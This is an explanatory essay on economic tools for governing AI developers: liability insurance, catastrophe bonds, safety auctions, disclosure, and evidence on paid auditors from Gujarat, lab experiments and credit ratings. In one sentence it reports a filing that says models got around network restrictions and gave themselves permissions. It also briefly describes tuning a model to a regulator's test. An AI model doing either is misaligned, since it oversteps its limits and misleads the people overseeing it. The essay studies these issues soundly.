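Insurers usually set prices from records of past losses, but hardly any such records exist for AI developers. Insuring ten developers for twenty years would provide 200 developer-years of experience. If each developer had a 1 in 200 chance of a major loss each year, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no major losses in that period. The models would also have changed many times during those years.

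Weil answers that insurers covered satellite launches, nuclear reactors and cyberattacks before they had a long record of losses. They need only a price at which they are willing to sell cover, and they can charge more when evidence is limited. That extra charge gives Calder a reason to let testers in. Weil also points out that commercial policies run for a year and cover a company's whole operations. A new frontier training run, or a decision to let anyone download a model, would trigger a fresh assessment. These are good answers to the claim that nobody would sell cover, but they don't show that the price would be accurate. If an insurer believed the chance was 1 in 200 when it was really 1 in 50, it would offer Calder $1.25 million for halving it, even though halving it would save $5 million in insured losses alone.

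Losses may also arrive together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies for $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer should expect ten a year, and more than twenty in fewer than one year in 500. If all 1,000 companies use Calder's model and one flaw hits them all, the insurer faces a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. The pure premium is $10,000 per company in both cases, but the insurer needs about fifty times as much in reserve in the second. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* (November 2025) reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon made the same distinction, saying the industry could handle a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims from one provider's error.

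Competition between insurers is a weaker safeguard than Weil suggests. He is right that an insurer that charges too little loses money on claims, but those losses may not come for a long time. If the yearly chance of a claim is 1 in 200, an underwriter who charges half the proper price has a 95% chance of going ten years without one, and may collect a bonus in each of those years.

An insurer with little capital has an even stronger reason to undercut. If it has $100 million and sells Calder $500 million of cover, it can't lose more than $100 million, so the risk costs it only $500,000 a year on average. It can charge $1 million and take the business from a sound insurer that has to charge at least $2.5 million. Solvency rules exist to prevent this, but a regulator has to know roughly how likely the large losses are to decide how much capital is enough. That requires some of the expertise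 Weil hopes the government could do without.

The government could avoid the estimate by requiring the full sum to be held in safe assets, as it is with a *catastrophe bond*. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes how such a bond would work for AI. The developer sets up a separate legal entity, investors buy the bond, and the entity holds their money as collateral. The developer pays the investors a regular sum, much like a premium. If a defined catastrophe happens, the collateral can be used to cover losses. Regulators could require a minimum amount of this cover for a licence.

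This arrangement doesn't require anyone to trust the insurer, but tying up $500 million is expensive. If investors want a return five percentage points above that of a safe investment, Calder pays $25 million a year, ten times the pure premium. Halving the risk might then take only 5% off the bill. The bond also needs a trigger that matches the real damage. *AI Governance through Markets* cites the 2024 CrowdStrike incident, in which a faulty software update disabled computers around the world, as a case where triggers did not match losses.

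Weil would spread the cost of harm that no private insurer can cover. All frontier developers could share liability for whatever one of them can't pay, as American nuclear operators already do. If a developer worth $2 billion caused $10 billion of harm, four others would owe $2 billion each, so each would have a reason to worry about its rivals' precautions. Public money could cover part of a larger loss, as it does for terrorism in the United States. Weil also wants courts to award punitive damages after near misses. If an incident had a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the developer would owe an extra $1 billion. These measures would improve incentives, but a government official or jury would have to estimate that chance, and a free public guarantee for developers would remove part of the price that insurance was supposed to create.

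### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Insurers have so far not priced most companies' AI risks separately. Older policies neither mention nor exclude AI, so they may cover losses it causes. The industry calls this *silent* cover, and a company that has it pays the same whether or not it uses AI carefully. Aon put more than 90% of insured AI risk under silent cover, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Hindustan Times article by a Wall Street Journal reporter.

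In 2025, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked US state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from corporate policies. AI Central's *The coverage gap* quotes from the filings. WR Berkley's wording would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which could cover products that merely contain AI. AIG told the Illinois regulator that claims from generative AI would probably increase, but that it had "no plans to implement" the exclusion immediately.

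The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk whose forms most American commercial insurers use, followed with standard exclusions in January 2026. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes the broadest, CG 40 47, which excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Another, CG 40 48, excludes only the personal and advertising injury, so a business could still claim if a chatbot's bad instructions led to a fire. A third applies to liability for products and completed work.

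The forms are optional, and Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes their rollout as limited. It cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026, but a filing only lets an insurer use an exclusion and doesn't add it to any policy. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* likewise found in April 2026 that many AI losses still fell under traditional policies. Professional liability insurance has changed faster. Between January 2025 and January 2026, insurers in that market went from not mentioning AI to using either explicit cover or absolute exclusions, the broker Willis found, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

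Companies that buy insurance are pushing back against AI exclusions through their brokers. Marsh, the largest broker, told leading insurers in October 2026 that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants government to help build a proper market. Exclusions have mixed effects on safety. They make a solvent company carry its own AI risk, which silent cover had let it ignore. But they apply equally to careful and careless companies, and a company that couldn't pay its victims anyway has little reason to change.

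Dedicated AI insurance policies price the risk, but only for small amounts of cover. Munich Re, a reinsurer, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, as Hindustan Times reports, while insurers that specialise in AI put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Some dedicated policies also have large gaps in coverage. Bloomberg Law mentions policies that cover only a listed model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems the customer can't explain. The black-box exclusion could rule out every leading language model. A law that required insurance would have to specify what the policy must cover as well as how much.

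George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. This shortage complicates Weil's proposal. He argues that if a developer can't afford its premium, the system is working, because the price steers it away from dangerous conduct. But if the law required $5 billion of cover and insurers would supply only $500 million, careful developers would be shut out along with reckless ones. The required minimum would have to start near what insurers can supply and rise as supply grows.

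Even a small policy can prompt what amounts to an audit, because insurers often test the AI system in simulations before they quote a price. According to Hindustan Times, major AI companies also buy specialty policies to reassure investors and regulators. These policies should be more reassuring when their limits are higher relative to the damage the developer could do. A $50 million policy on a developer that could do $10 billion of damage shows that an insurer will risk 0.5% of that amount on the developer's safety.

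The voluntary accord of September 2026 encourages companies to record safety problems internally. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that when a company records such a problem, an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover the personal liability of the company's executives. That would give executives a reason to fix recorded problems, but also a reason to avoid recording them.

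### AIUC-1

The closest thing to the early Underwriters Laboratories is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup backed by the Lloyd's of London insurance market. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers AI agents, which carry out tasks for a business instead of only answering questions. Rune Kvist, a co-founder who used to work at Anthropic, told Fortune (2025) that insurance creates a financial incentive to reduce risk and that insurers can require particular steps before certification.

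According to LRQA, a firm that offers audits against the standard, certification auditors examine a company's policies, controls and technical safeguards under six principles. Its AI agents also undergo thousands of simulated attacks every quarter, which test for problems such as jailbreaks and invented facts. Early adopters include UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs' certification led to an insurance policy for its voice agents.

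Quarterly testing suits software that changes every few weeks better than a yearly inspection would. The incentives are harder to judge. AIUC writes the standard, provides audits against it and underwrites insurance based on the results, according to Why You Should Join, a newsletter that promotes startups to job-seekers. If AIUC pays claims with its own money, it loses money when a lenient certificate leads to a claim. If it mostly earns fees and commission while other insurers pay, it has the same interest in easy certificates as any auditor that wants more clients. The main test of the standard is whether certified agents cause fewer losses than uncertified ones, but it launched in 2025 and hasn't had time to show that. AIUC-1 also deals with businesses that use agents, so it is little help in deciding whether a developer like Calder should release its next model.

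### An auction for safer models

An insurer's discount rewards safety only to the extent that safety reduces claims. A regulator could instead pay for safety directly and let developers compete for the money. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a scheme.

The regulator sets a minimum safety level and a deadline. Each developer bids by spending money to make its model safer. The regulator tests the submitted models and bars any that fall below the minimum. It then pairs the rest at random and gives the developer of the safer model in each pair an extra reward, such as a tax credit or a faster approval. Both models may go on sale. Economists call this an *all-pay auction* because the losers have also spent their money, whereas losers in Vickrey's auction pay nothing.

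Under a fixed minimum with no reward, every developer that takes part spends just enough to pass. With the reward, Bornstein and colleagues prove that each will spend more. Let *p* be the cost of reaching the minimum, *v* what the reward is worth to a developer, and *F*(*v*) the chance that a random rival values it less. In equilibrium the developer spends

*b* = *p* + *vF*(*v*) − ∫₀ᵛ *F*(*z*) d*z*.

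The middle term is the developer's expected reward, and the integral is the part it keeps as profit. Suppose the minimum costs $20 million to reach, all developers find that worth paying, and the reward is equally likely to be worth anything from zero to $10 million to each of them. The formula then gives an extra spend of *v*²/20, in millions of dollars.

| Value of the reward | Chance of winning | Total spending | Average gain from the contest |
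|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 20% | $20.2 million | $0.2 million |
| $5 million | 50% | $21.25 million | $1.25 million |
| $8 million | 80% | $23.2 million | $3.2 million |

On average across all developers, the contest raises safety spending by about $1.7 million per developer, in return for rewards worth about $3.3 million per developer.

Random pairing can be unfair, since the second-safest model may be paired with the safest and win nothing. Bornstein and colleagues suggest either repeating the pairing many times and sharing out the reward by wins, or rewarding each developer by rank, so that the middle one gets half.

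In the paper's simulations, spending on compliance rose by about 20% over the fixed minimum and participation by about 15%. The abstract calls the first figure a rise in "compliance rates", but the simulations measured money spent. The paper assumes that more spending always produces more safety, but how much more depends on the shape of that relationship. Part of the gain also comes from comparing a scheme that pays rewards with one that doesn't. A fairer comparison would be with a scheme that spends the same budget differently, such as on a grant to every developer that exceeds a higher minimum.

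The paper tests the curve in one case, using image classifiers trained to recognise gender. Raising the share of a minority group in the training data from 5% to 50% reduced a standard measure of unequal error rates from 22.55 to 9.38. Spending on more balanced data therefore improved fairness, in a setting where fairness has an agreed measure that anyone with the test images can compute.

Calder's regulator would have no such measure for the chance that a model helps with a cyberattack on a power grid. The proof assumes that the developer's test data and the regulator's come from the same source, and that a single score captures safety. Bornstein and colleagues leave the testing procedure to future work, but suggest giving regulators access to the models and using audits and the threat of legal action to keep developers truthful. They also cite the Future of Life Institute's safety index,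 in which experts grade AI companies, as evidence that a regulator could do the scoring. But experts' grades are rough, and companies would contest them far more if millions of dollars depended on small differences.

Poor measurement can discourage real safety work and encourage developers to game the test. Suppose that $3 million of safety work would raise Calder's chance of an $8 million reward from 50% to 90% under an accurate test. The work brings in $3.2 million on average, so Calder does it. If a cruder test means the same work raises the chance only to 60%, it brings in $800,000 and Calder doesn't do it. And if spending $500,000 to tune the model to the regulator's questions would also raise the chance to 90%, Calder will do that instead. The auction is therefore best suited to properties that regulators can already measure well, such as error rates across groups. Even then, the bids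 depend on what the reward is worth to developers, and the regulator has to decide separately how much extra safety is worth paying for.

### Disclosure to investors, buyers and insurers

*AI Governance through Markets*, by Philip Moreira Tomei, Rupal Jain and Matija Franklin, proposes that developers report the same facts in the same form so that insurers, customers and investors can price the risk. Investors matter because they manage so much money. The paper puts 1% of professionally managed assets at about $330 billion, compared with the $46 million that the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety gave in 2023, though it notes that the two amounts aren't really comparable.

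Developers would report, among other things, where their training data came from, how they want the model to behave, and the scale, frequency and results of attacks during testing. They would also publish their quarterly spending on computing for training, for safety work and for serving customers. Smaller companies would report less. The paper cites research in which tripling a startup's compliance costs turned a 13% profit margin into a 7% loss.

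A formula shows why a company might want to disclose. An investor values a project at

*E* − *λσ*,

where *E* is the expected return, *σ* measures how uncertain it is, and *λ* is the investor's dislike of uncertainty. Take a project with an expected return of $100 million, an uncertainty of $40 million and a *λ* of 0.5. It is worth $80 million to the investor. If disclosure halves the uncertainty, the value rises to $90 million, and the company can raise money on better terms.

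But *E* contains only the investor's own returns, and the paper notes that it leaves out harm to outsiders unless someone adds it. Even if disclosure told investors exactly how likely Calder's model is to damage other people's computers, they would still care only about the share of the damage that reduces Calder's profits. In the paper, *λ* can also rise or fall when investors know less than the company does, because poor information may scare them off or make them overconfident. The formula therefore can't predict whether disclosure would bring a developer more money or less.

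The evidence comes from other industries. Owners of commercial buildings replaced roofs when insurance premiums went up. Zoom hired outside security firms after criticism of its encryption, then improved the encryption. NASA's strict purchasing rules raised standards among the Apollo programme's suppliers. BP changed its practices under pressure from investors after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which had cut its market value by $105 billion. These cases show that money can change what companies do. However, the pressure on BP came after the harm was done, and none of the cases tests standardised disclosure by an AI developer.

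The paper acknowledges that inconsistent measures let companies exaggerate their environmental record, and suggests that standard measures might prevent similar exaggeration about AI safety, or "safety washing". Standard measures help only if they are hard to inflate. Calder could double its reported safety spending by relabelling ordinary engineering, and an outsider would need an audit to notice.

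Anthropic's preparations for a public share offering in 2026 give an early look at how investors respond to safety disclosures. Anthropic warns in its registration statement that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (National Law Review, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). It also discloses that models have got around network restrictions and given themselves permissions they didn't have, according to Bloomberg Law, which says the offering was reportedly six times oversubscribed. The number of orders doesn't show whether the warnings lowered the price investors were willing to pay. But shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, so a warning about harm far beyond the company's value gives them little reason to pay less.

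## Experiments on auditors, experts and truthful reporting

The proposals in the last few sections depend on predictions about how people respond to incentives. Researchers have tested some of these predictions on pollution auditors, students and online workers. None of the experiments described here involved AI evaluators, so each result needs some adjustment before it applies to a developer like Calder. (Calder's numbers are still invented.)

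### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The most relevant experiment took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own audit firm. The firm was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and to the state's pollution control board.

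Although the rules looked strict, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, and the board gave them only a cursory review. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for an inaccurate report. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

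*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Most were textile plants, where a proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees. An auditor who charges less than the measurements cost is probably not taking all of them. The low price was evidence of this because every auditor had to follow the same procedure, so an outsider could work out what it cost. AI audits vary much more, so a low price could also mean that the auditor had agreed to do less.

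With the board's help, the researchers took all 473 plants in two regions that seemed to need this kind of audit. They randomly put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old system. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
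3. Technicians from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. They measured the same pollutants at the same places.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the technicians'. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

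Near the end of the second year, the technicians also repeated readings at plants under the old system. The auditors there didn't know that anyone might check their work, so their reports show what they did when they didn't expect to be caught. For example, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the technicians found that 59% did. The auditors also reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of plants, but only 19% of the technicians' readings were in that range.

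The table covers all the pollutants together.

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to technicians | 56% | 62% |
| Overstatement by auditors | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of plants as just under the particle limit, compared with 14% in the technicians' readings.

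The same audit firms reported more honestly at plants with the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so better firms replacing worse ones can't explain the improvement. Nine firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at the plants with the new rules.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new rules polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the overall difference, which dropped to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings.

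Honest audits reduced pollution mainly at the dirtiest plants, probably because the board was much more likely to punish them seriously. The share of readings within the limit therefore hardly changed. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities less than 10% of the time when the plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but more than 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit.

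### Why nobody knows which part worked

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Testing them separately would have required many more plants. Duflo and colleagues also expected some of the changes to fail on their own. If nobody checked their work, auditors could pocket the higher pay or pass some of it back to the plant. Re-checks would be a weak deterrent if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would bring in business. Assigning auditors wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of an audit.

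The accuracy pay began a year after the other new rules, which gives some evidence about its separate effect. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy pay started. The other plants showed no jump. This suggests the pay made auditors more honest, but it started at the same time for all of those auditors, so another change at the start of the second year could have caused the jump.

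Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the results could weaken over a longer period, for example if the technicians began to collude with the auditors.

### From chimneys to AI models

The experiment supports the suggestion in California's November 2026 recommendations that the state assign auditors to AI developers. But assignment was only one part of the Gujarat package. If California assigned Calder an auditor but let Calder negotiate the fee, Calder could still push the fee below the cost of careful work.

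The re-checks would be the hardest part to copy. A whole audit in Gujarat had a flat fee of about $900, while METR's Hugging Face inquiry used $400,000 worth of AI processing. The Gujarat technicians could also arrive unannounced. A second AI team could test Calder's general tier without notice through ordinary accounts, but it would need Calder's cooperation to test an unreleased model or read internal records. In one respect a model is easier to re-check than a chimney, because Calder can store the exact version the first team tested, whereas a plant's emissions change from day to day.

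Two honest teams may disagree even when they test the same version, because a team with more time, better tools or more processing power may get past safeguards that the other could not. It would then be unclear whether the less successful team had been lazy or had a smaller budget. Auditors in Gujarat had a standard way to take each measurement and a legal limit to compare it with. Calder's auditors may have neither, and Calder can dispute whatever standard they choose.

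Honest disagreement causes fewer errors when there are many findings to check. Suppose, as an invented example, that a second team disagrees with 30% of a diligent firm's findings and 50% of a lenient firm's, and that the disagreements are independent. If the state re-checks 100 findings from each firm and penalises any firm with 40 or more disagreements, it will wrongly penalise a diligent firm about 2% of the time and miss a lenient one about as often. If it re-checks only four findings and penalises firms with two or more disagreements, those error rates rise to 35% and 31%.

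The Gujarat auditors reported more than 13,000 readings in two years, while an AI auditor may give only a few overall verdicts. An AI audit would be easier to check if it reported many small measurements that someone else could repeat, such as how often each of 200 listed attacks succeeded. Broader judgments, such as whether Calder's managers took the results seriously, would still be hard to check.

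Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs a lot of time to get to know a client, as financial auditors do. An AI auditor might need months to understand Calder's systems, so a new random assignment every year would waste much of that effort. But a longer assignment also gives the auditor more time to become friendly with Calder, which makes the re-checks more important.

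### Students as experts and customers

In the theory of credence goods, customers want good service, unlike the plants in Gujarat, and either verifiability or liability should be enough to keep experts honest.

In 2011, Dulleck and colleagues tested this in a laboratory with 936 students, who played 16 rounds for money in groups of four sellers and four customers. Each customer had an even chance of needing a cheap treatment, which cost the seller 2 points, or an expensive one, which cost 6. A sufficient treatment was worth 10 points to the customer and an insufficient one nothing. Sellers posted prices, and customers decided whether to trade. Only the seller then learned what the customer needed. Anyone who didn't trade received 1.6 points.

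The experiment had 16 versions, covering every combination of four conditions. Under liability, sellers couldn't supply too little. Under verifiability, they had to charge for the treatment they supplied. With reputation, customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before. With competition, customers could choose among the four sellers. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of customers whom sellers undertreated, followed by the percentage they overtreated.

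| Protection | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation | Competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 / 6 | 56 / 6 | 73 / 8 | 64 / 10 |
| Verifiability | 60 / 5 | 38 / 12 | 53 / 13 | 36 / 19 |
| Liability | 0 / 3 | 0 / 8 | 0 / 6 | 0 / 13 |
| Liability and verifiability | 0 / 3 | 0 / 7 | 0 / 12 | 0 / 9 |

The zeros follow from the rules of the game. But liability also made customers willing to trade. Without reputation or competition, customers and sellers achieved 84% of the possible gains from trade with liability, compared with 18% with no protection and 16% with verifiability, which should have worked as well as liability.

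Verifiability works in theory when the seller earns the same margin on both treatments, but it failed because sellers rarely set such prices. The most common prices were 6 points for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. At those prices the seller earns 4 points on the cheap treatment and 2 on the expensive one, and so has a reason to undertreat. The prices still look fair, because an honest seller would share the gains equally with the customer. With verifiability alone, about 95% of sellers' price pairs favoured undertreatment and only about 4% had equal margins. Even the sellers with equal margins overtreated 40% of the time.

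When customers had no protection, competition raised the share who traded from 45% to 73%, but the share of possible gains that customers and sellers achieved stayed low, at 13%. Customers would have earned more on average by staying out of the market. So rapid growth in sales of AI audits wouldn't be good evidence that the audits were worth buying.

Reputation alone did little. With reputation, competition and verifiability together, undertreatment fell to 36% and the gains rose to 46% of the maximum, still far below the gains under liability.

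These results weaken the case for attestations, which provide only verifiability. Calder's auditor might still recommend whichever audit earned it the most. Professional firms may set prices more carefully than students do. A regulator could also require equal margins on short and long audits, but the results from the few sellers in the experiment who had equal margins don't suggest that this would work reliably.

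The success of liability is harder to apply to AI, because the laboratory enforced it perfectly and for free, while Calder's customers would have to sue and show that a proper audit would have found the flaw. When liability was combined with competition, sellers also cut their prices so far that they earned only about 1.2 points a round, less than the 1.6 they would have received for not trading. If AI auditors did the same, some would leave a market that already has too few of them.

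The students also had an advantage over people who rely on audits, because they learned their earnings after every round. With no liability, reputation or competition, customers traded in the next round 57% of the time after a sufficient treatment and 32% of the time after an insufficient one. Someone who relies on a careless AI audit may never find out that it was careless, so reputation could have even less effect on AI auditors.

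Even with none of the four conditions in place, 27% of sellers supplied the right treatment in all 16 rounds. Some AI evaluators might be similarly honest, but developers may not keep hiring them.

### Asking buyers what a test is worth

Under Clarke's method for buying a public good, each participant does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. Laboratory subjects often fail to see this. Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, ran simple tests of one version. Mori and Kawagoe (2001) tested it on a yes-or-no decision about a project of fixed size. In both experiments, the researchers told subjects what the project was worth to them, and the subjects reported that value less than half the time. Attiyeh and colleagues had expected a much better result, couldn't explain the failure, and concluded that the mechanism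 didn't deserve further practical consideration.

Mori and Kawagoe's explanation is that honesty is never worse than another report, but in any particular situation some dishonest reports do just as well. In the earlier example, three parties share the $90,000 cost of a test, the customer values it at $70,000, and the other two report $50,000 between them. The customer pays $40,000 in all whether it reports $40,000, $70,000 or $500,000, so if it exaggerates, it can't tell from the result that this was a mistake. Exaggerating does harm only when the others report much less. If they reported $10,000 between them and the customer reported $500,000, the test would be bought and the customer would pay $80,000 for a test it values at $70,000.

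The mechanism can also get stuck in an equilibrium in which people misreport and nobody gains by changing alone. *Secure Implementation Experiments* (2006) found that subjects were significantly more likely to report honestly under a mechanism without such equilibria. Letting the group choose how much to buy, instead of voting yes or no, also helps, because any false report can then leave the person who makes it worse off, and people learn from the losses. Simple rules aren't enough to make people report honestly, though. Laboratory subjects seldom bid their true valuations even in Vickrey's second-price auction, and they usually bid too much.

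A simpler alternative is to ask for voluntary contributions. *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* compared this with Clarke's method when all subjects knew one another's payoffs. Voluntary contributions produced larger total gains and were better at leaving nobody worse off. But this setup favours contributions, because people who know what a project is worth to everyone can work out who needs to pay. In theory, Clarke's method works better when valuations are private, as they would be among Calder's customers.

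Companies might do better than laboratory subjects because they can hire an economist to explain the rules and have more money at stake. But the subjects knew exactly what the project was worth to them, while a bank would have to estimate how much a test of Calder's model would save it in losses from break-ins that may never happen. If people misreport a value they have just been told, a bank's report of a value it has had to guess deserves little confidence. Anyone who uses such a mechanism to buy AI evaluations should at least tell participants that reporting truthfully serves them best, and run practice rounds in which exaggeration costs them money.

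### Paying people to match each other

The main weakness of peer prediction is that evaluators can agree on an answer without examining anything. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people would exploit this, using about 2,000 workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

The players imagined they were children collecting sweets at Halloween. Their group visited one of two equally likely houses. M&M's made up 20% of the sweets at one house and 70% at the other, and the rest were gummy bears. Each player secretly received one sweet and then claimed to have either an M&M or a gummy bear. A clown paid them according to how their claims compared. Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they could see a summary of the others' earlier claims.

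In the first version, a player whose claim matched another player's earned $1.50 if both had claimed M&M's and $1.20 if both had claimed gummy bears. A mismatch paid 10 or 30 cents. Each player's bonus was the average over all rounds. Players would earn about 91 cents a round if everyone in their group was honest, but $1.50 if everyone always claimed M&M's. By the end, about 46% of the groups were always claiming M&M's, and only about 5% had settled on honesty.

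Gao and colleagues then made both kinds of match pay $1.50, hoping that players would find it harder to agree on an answer. About 36% of the groups settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common. The researchers also tried two more complicated rules for groups of four. Under the first, it no longer made sense for everybody to give the same answer, while under the second, doing so paid only 15 cents, compared with an average of 50 cents for honesty. Few groups coordinated on a fixed set of answers under these rules, but none settled on honesty. Under the first rule, more than half of the players answered almost at random.

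In the last version, each person played alone for a flat 90 cents a round. Two-thirds told the truth throughout, although they had no financial reason to.

Flat pay may not work as well for AI evaluators. Looking at a sweet takes no effort, and these players gained nothing by lying. An evaluator paid a flat fee for testing Calder's model could save weeks of work by skipping the tests, and might win more business by reporting good news. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may be better suited to tasks in which telling the truth takes much more effort than gaming the payment. AI evaluation fits that description fairly well.

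This experiment also used an older kind of payment rule than Dasgupta and Ghosh's, which doesn't reward evaluators for always saying "safe". Simulations using data from peer grading in online courses suggest that newer rules are better at sustaining honesty. Gao and colleagues also cite a 2012 survey in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when a related method rewarded them for honesty. But evidence that such methods make people more truthful is limited and mostly weak, partly because the rules are hard to explain.

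Many groups of online workers settled on a shared answer within 20 rounds, even though they had never met and couldn't talk. This is a concern for AI evaluation because the evaluators of the most capable models are a small group who can read one another's reports and discuss their methods. If most of the models they test turn out to be safe, "safe" would be the obvious answer for them to settle on, as "gummy bears" was for the workers.

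## What happened when other industries paid for their own audits

The researchers in Gujarat could choose which kind of auditor each plant got. Researchers can rarely do this in other industries, so most of the evidence on paid auditors comes from comparing periods, places or customers that already differed. An auditor that approves most of its clients may be lenient or may have good clients, and researchers need some way to tell which.

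### When bond issuers started to pay

A credit rating is a letter grade, from AAA down to D, that estimates how likely a company or government is to repay its debt. Some pension funds may hold only "investment-grade" bonds, which means BBB− or better, and banks' capital requirements depend on the ratings of the bonds they own. A better rating therefore lets a company borrow at a lower interest rate.

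Rating agencies used to charge investors. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites an observation that the agencies stopped doing this in the early 1970s, just as cheap photocopying spread. Investors could copy a rating and pass it on, much as a bank could pass on a finding about Calder's model.

Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The average rise was equivalent to moving about one bond in five up a rating category. That lowered the interest rate by about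 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer $51,000 a year.

Using Moody's as a benchmark addresses the possibility that bonds became safer, because Moody's would then have raised its ratings too. S&P's ratings also rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating, as expected if S&P was pleasing its new customers. But a higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate. According to Becker and Milbourn, agencies consider a company's private information only if the company pays them, so S&P may have learned good news after 1974 that it couldn't have known before. It may also have rated bonds too harshly while investors were paying.

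The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends having issuers pay for their own ratings in *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020). It points out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis, those with lower ratings defaulted more often. This is a weak defence, because ratings can rank securities correctly by risk and still all be too high.

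Going back to charging investors might not solve the problem either. In a draft paper, *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones, which charges investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want risky, high-yield bonds to carry good ratings because good ratings reduce the capital they need to hold those bonds. AI customers could develop similar preferences. If a regulator let banks use only certified models, a bank might care more about getting its favourite model certified than about learning the model's flaws.

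### When a third agency gained ground

Moody's and S&P dominated the market until a smaller agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and road transport. Becker and Milbourn used these differences between industries to see how Moody's and S&P responded to competition.

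Moody's and S&P's ratings rose more where Fitch gained more market share. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step rise (from A− to A, for example) for about one company in five. The estimate fell to one in nine when Becker and Milbourn followed the same companies over time and adjusted for their finances.

Ratings also became a worse guide to default. Companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade companies where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. This is better evidence of lower quality than the rise in ratings, which could have happened because companies in some industries really became safer. Becker and Milbourn also checked whether Fitch had grown in industries where default was hard to predict. Accounting figures predicted default as well in the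 industries where Fitch had grown as elsewhere, so the problem seemed to lie with the ratings.

Becker and Milbourn think this happened because competition lowered the agencies' expected profits, which gave them less reason to protect their reputations. Issuers leaving for a more generous agency can't explain much of it. Moody's and S&P rate nearly all publicly issued American corporate bonds, whether or not the issuer pays, so a company couldn't escape a bad rating by hiring Fitch.

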